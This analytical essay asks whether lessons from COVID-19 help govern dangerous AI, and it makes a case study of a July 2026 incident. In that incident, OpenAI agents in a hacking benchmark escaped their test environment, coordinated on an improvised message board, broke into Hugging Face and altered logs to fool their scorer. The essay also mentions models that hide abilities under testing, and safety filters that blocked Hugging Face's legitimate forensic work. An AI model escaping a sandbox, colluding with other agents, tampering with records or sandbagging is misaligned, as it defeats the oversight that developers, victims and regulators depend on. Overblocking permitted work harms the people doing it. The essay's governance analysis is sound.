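In the July 2026 interview, which Pekingnology translated, the journalist asked Xue what makes AI harder to govern than climate change or international public health. Xue answered that AI's development is highly uncertain and extremely fast, and that governance tends to lag behind the technology because a government has to make laws carefully. He didn't say what public health officials had learned or whether AI regulators could use it.

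Earlier in the interview, when asked about preparing for AI's risks, he said that "new problems cannot be addressed by relying on past experience". He was comparing new technologies with older ones. Society once had decades or even a century to adapt to an invention, he said, but a new technology can now arrive "like a tsunami". The comparison did not include epidemics, so the remark does not seem to reject lessons from COVID-19.

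Xue also called advance preparation essential, and nobody can prepare without using some experience. His two remarks are consistent if he means that regulators should keep general habits, such as planning ahead, but distrust detailed precedents. On that reading, regulators could still learn something from COVID-19 about how organisations behave in an emergency, even if they can learn little from a virus about how an AI model behaves.

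### What the argument has to assume

Neither Yu Yang nor Xue spells out an argument from COVID-19 to the control of dangerous AI, so the version here is a reconstruction. To conclude that China's epidemic experience will help it control AI, a supporter needs four premises:

- the danger shows itself early
- the people who see it report it
- the state can find the source and isolate it
- the state can reverse a response that turns out to be mistaken.

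The best reason to expect early signs of AI risks is that engineers can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas people usually notice a new virus when someone falls ill. A company can also monitor how people use a model that runs on its own servers. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI has caught scams, influence campaigns and malware projects this way.

Doctors, however, use a case definition, a list of symptoms and test results, to decide whom to count. Tsinghua CISS found that loss of control over AI has no agreed definition in Chinese. Two companies could therefore see the same behaviour and only one might think it worth recording. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that AI safety is harder to test than conventional cybersecurity and that traditional management methods fit it poorly. Medicine also has no close equivalent to a model that recognises a test and hides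 its abilities.

Incidents are most likely to be reported when there is a victim outside the developer, who wants help and has little to hide. Rules can also make it less risky for developers to report incidents themselves. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Six American companies have also agreed to share information about risks through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

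The person who first sees a dangerous test result usually works for the company that would lose money because of it. This conflict of interest is like the one in Wuhan. According to Zhang and colleagues, a Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations. The other ten may have told regulators privately, but outsiders can't check.

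Isolation may be easier for some AI systems than for a virus. The most capable models need large data centres, and officials can find out who runs them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies that provide computing power could cut off a runaway system's access to hardware. The advantage disappears once people have copies of the model on their own computers.

A mistaken response also looks easier to reverse with AI than in a pandemic. A regulator who mistakenly delays a safe model for a month can allow its release the next month. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 because of a problem with the content. A pause like this inconveniences users, whereas under lockdown families can lose their income and patients can miss treatment.

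This premise is weak because it covers only the response. In the *Science* article that Xue co-wrote, Bengio and colleagues warned that a loss of human control could be irreversible. A state that acts too late may therefore never be able to correct its mistake. Some responses are also hard to undo. A government that monitored every user's conversations to catch dangerous requests might keep the system for other purposes, as some local authorities tried to do with the health code.

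### Three cases compared

The premises hold to very different degrees in an outbreak, the discovery that a public model is dangerous, and the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

| Premise | Disease outbreak | Dangerous ability in a public model | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signs | Usually, once people fall ill | Only if someone tests for the ability | Yes, but OpenAI missed them |
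| Reporting | Depends on officials' incentives | Must be fast, but partly secret | Fast by the victim, late by the developer |
| Isolation | Possible without finding every case | Almost impossible for the model itself | Achieved by the two companies |
| Reversible response | Yes, often at a high cost | A warning, yes; the release, no | Yes, at a low cost |

Even an outbreak doesn't fully satisfy the premises. People can spread COVID-19 before they have symptoms, and the officials who first hear of a new disease may not report it. After SARS, governments revised the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the spread of disease, to make outbreaks harder to conceal. Since 2007 the treaty has allowed the World Health Organization (WHO) to consider reports from scientists, the press and other unofficial sources as well as from governments, but there is no comparable treaty for AI.

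### A dangerous model that anyone can download

Suppose a Chinese company releases an open model, and a university team later finds that it can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The team could test the model without asking the company because it was open, but a public warning would also tell terrorists which model to download. In an epidemic, a warning helps people protect themselves, so health officials should normally publish it quickly. In the AI case, the team would need a confidential way to reach both the company and the government before publishing any details.

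The comparison with an epidemic fails most clearly on isolation. If each infected person would infect 2.5 others, an outbreak shrinks once officials prevent more than 60 percent of those infections, because each person then infects fewer than 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 other. Officials can therefore contain an outbreak even if they miss many cases.

Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded the dangerous model and the authorities have a 99.9 percent chance of removing each copy (an invented and very optimistic figure). On average, ten copies would remain. The chance of removing every copy is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, and anyone who still has one can make as many more as they like.

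Officials could still restrict access to other things a criminal needs. Someone who wants to make a pathogen may have to buy genetic material, and the London scientists, whose statement Tsinghua AIR published, want compulsory screening of such orders. Screening would help, but this kind of defence works only when misuse requires something officials can control. A cyberattack may require only the model and a computer.

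If the university team was wrong about the danger, the company would lose only a few weeks before putting the model back online, whereas it could not take back the release of a model it had wrongly thought safe. Zero-COVID's lesson about excessive control therefore applies weakly to a short delay before release. It applies more strongly to a rule that keeps useful open models off the market for years, because people would lose the benefits and the state might never find out whether the rule was necessary.

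### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack is a useful test case because companies have published an unusual amount about it. OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, and OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. They had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in software for installing packages and used it to get out of the test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives most of the following dates.

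| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The activity that leads to the attack begins. |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins. |
| 11 to 13 July | The attack reaches its peak. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it without knowing who is responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert. |
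| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports. |

OpenAI found that unintended communication among its agents rose sharply during training, and it admits that some signals could have led to an earlier response. METR and Redwood later identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI noticed in time. The agents also put much effort into altering the logs of their own actions to hide their cheating from the automated scorer. This differs from a pandemic, in which medical records can contain errors but the virus doesn't alter them.

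Officials in Wuhan had alarming findings and didn't warn the public, whereas OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done until about a week after the peak. Once it had evidence, it published within a day. A rule like China's, which gives companies four hours to report a cybersecurity incident, would have changed little if the time ran from discovery. Better monitoring would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

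The victim, Hugging Face, was much quicker, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms that Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. It could stop the intruder without identifying it, much as doctors can isolate patients before a laboratory has identified the disease.

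OpenAI could then isolate the prototype model behind the attack because nobody else had a copy. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. If the model had been open, Hugging Face could still have closed the hole in its own defences, but nobody could have withdrawn the model from circulation.

The attack also produced a small example of excessive control. Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters, meant to stop attackers, blocked the work because the records contained attack code. Staff instead used an open model that they ran themselves, the kind of model that worries TC260. Tom's Hardware says it came from China. Within days, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access without the restrictive filters, which supports the premise that companies can reverse a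 bad safeguard quickly.

In other respects, much still depended on the companies' goodwill. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's August report leaves out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. The company gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, but asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, although the activity had begun in May.

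Independent review still made a difference. OpenAI said in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to find the test answers. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and had attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. A regulator who relied on the July account would have focused on protecting the answers and might have missed the more worrying problem that the agents were trying to deceive whoever checked their work.

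The case offers little evidence about whether a state can find and isolate the source, the premise that matters most for China, because two American companies did nearly all of this themselves. It shows that a developer can lose track of its own agents, which could also happen to a Chinese company, but not how quickly Chinese officials would find out or what they would do.

### Wallach's comparison of international bodies

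Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University and a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council (a New York organisation separate from the Carnegie Endowment), linked AI and public health in a May 2020 council webinar, *Agile Global Governance*. He said that both need international cooperation and that the bodies responsible for it are slow, weak and widely distrusted. This comparison doesn't depend on any likeness between a model and a virus. Wallach thought the WHO needed serious reform but that governments could hardly attend to this during a pandemic.

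Wallach also described the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in a 1980 book. A technology is easiest to regulate when it is new, but people don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, society depends on it and change is difficult. Wallach thought regulators could still act, and wanted them to try many modest measures early and develop the ones that worked. This is close to Xue's idea of revisable rules. He believed there was still some time to do this for AI, because society had not yet handed much decision-making to it.

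He had been organising an International Congress for the Governance of AI in Prague in April 2020, with companies, governments, civil society and poorly represented countries. He had invited Fu Ying, who later helped build China's AI safety network, to be a vice chair. COVID-19 forced him to postpone the meeting. The postponement illustrates his fear that societies will be so busy reacting to crises that they lose the ability to shape the future.

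Events that spring and summer supported his view of international bodies. Taylor (2021), in *The global governance of pandemics*, recalls that many EU countries unilaterally closed their borders and restricted trade in medical goods. At the end of May, President Trump announced that the United States would end its relationship with the WHO. By July, critics were accusing the United States of buying up most of the next three months' supply of remdesivir, a COVID-19 drug. All this happened despite a treaty that governments had revised after SARS to deal with such emergencies.

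Wallach's comparison is easier to defend than the argument from China's domestic experience because it relies on fewer assumptions, but it also supports fewer conclusions. It gives a good reason to set up channels such as the US–China incident line before an emergency, and to expect governments to ignore them under pressure. An official in Beijing couldn't use it to decide what to do about a dangerous model. Wallach praised phone-based contact tracing and worried about surveillance, but he didn't offer either country's outbreak control as an example to follow for AI.

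### What carries over, and what would settle the rest

The lessons about people and organisations carry over best. An engineer with an alarming test result needs legal protection and a way to reach the authorities without needing permission from the manager whose product is at risk, just as a doctor in a provincial hospital does. The case for these protections depends on how people behave when bad news threatens their careers, and hardly at all on the kind of danger involved.

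It is also worth acting before a threat is fully understood. Hugging Face stopped its intruder before anyone knew who had sent it. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. China's revised disease law lets officials respond to an illness before it is identified, and a future AI law could give them the same power over an unreleased model.

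Another lesson of zero-COVID is that emergency powers need an end date, a way to appeal and a plan for relaxing them. An order to suspend an AI service needs these safeguards as much as a lockdown does, particularly when the officials who issue the order fear punishment for doing too little.

Containing a threat after it emerges, as in an epidemic, works only for AI models that stay on known servers. For open models, nearly all the protection has to come before release. China's experience with epidemics offers little guidance on that stage, because officials in an epidemic never have to decide whether to release the virus.

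Chinese officials could settle some of the remaining questions by running an AI emergency exercise and publishing the results. For example, the CAC could tell a developer at 02:00, without warning, that one of its agents was copying itself to outside computers. A useful report would record when the company's managers responded, which office took charge, how long engineers took to stop the agent, and whether any copies remained. If the agent ran for two days while ministries argued about who was responsible, the premise about isolation would look weak, even if the emergency plan was good.

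As with epidemic drills, an exercise can't show whether people would report a real danger. The best evidence would be an incident record with the times of the first warning, the first report to the government, the decision to act and the public announcement. It should include near misses and false alarms, because a list of successes would leave out the cases in which a company stayed silent or a regulator overreacted. It should also identify who raised the alarm, because several reports from developers about their own unreleased models would support the premise about reporting far better than complaints from victims would.

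To check whether early warning works, independent testers could examine models after release and compare their findings with the developers' earlier results. If they repeatedly found dangerous abilities that the official tests had missed, China could not count on detecting such dangers in time. Researchers could judge whether officials reverse their mistakes by looking at how long wrongly suspended services stayed offline and whether any won an appeal.
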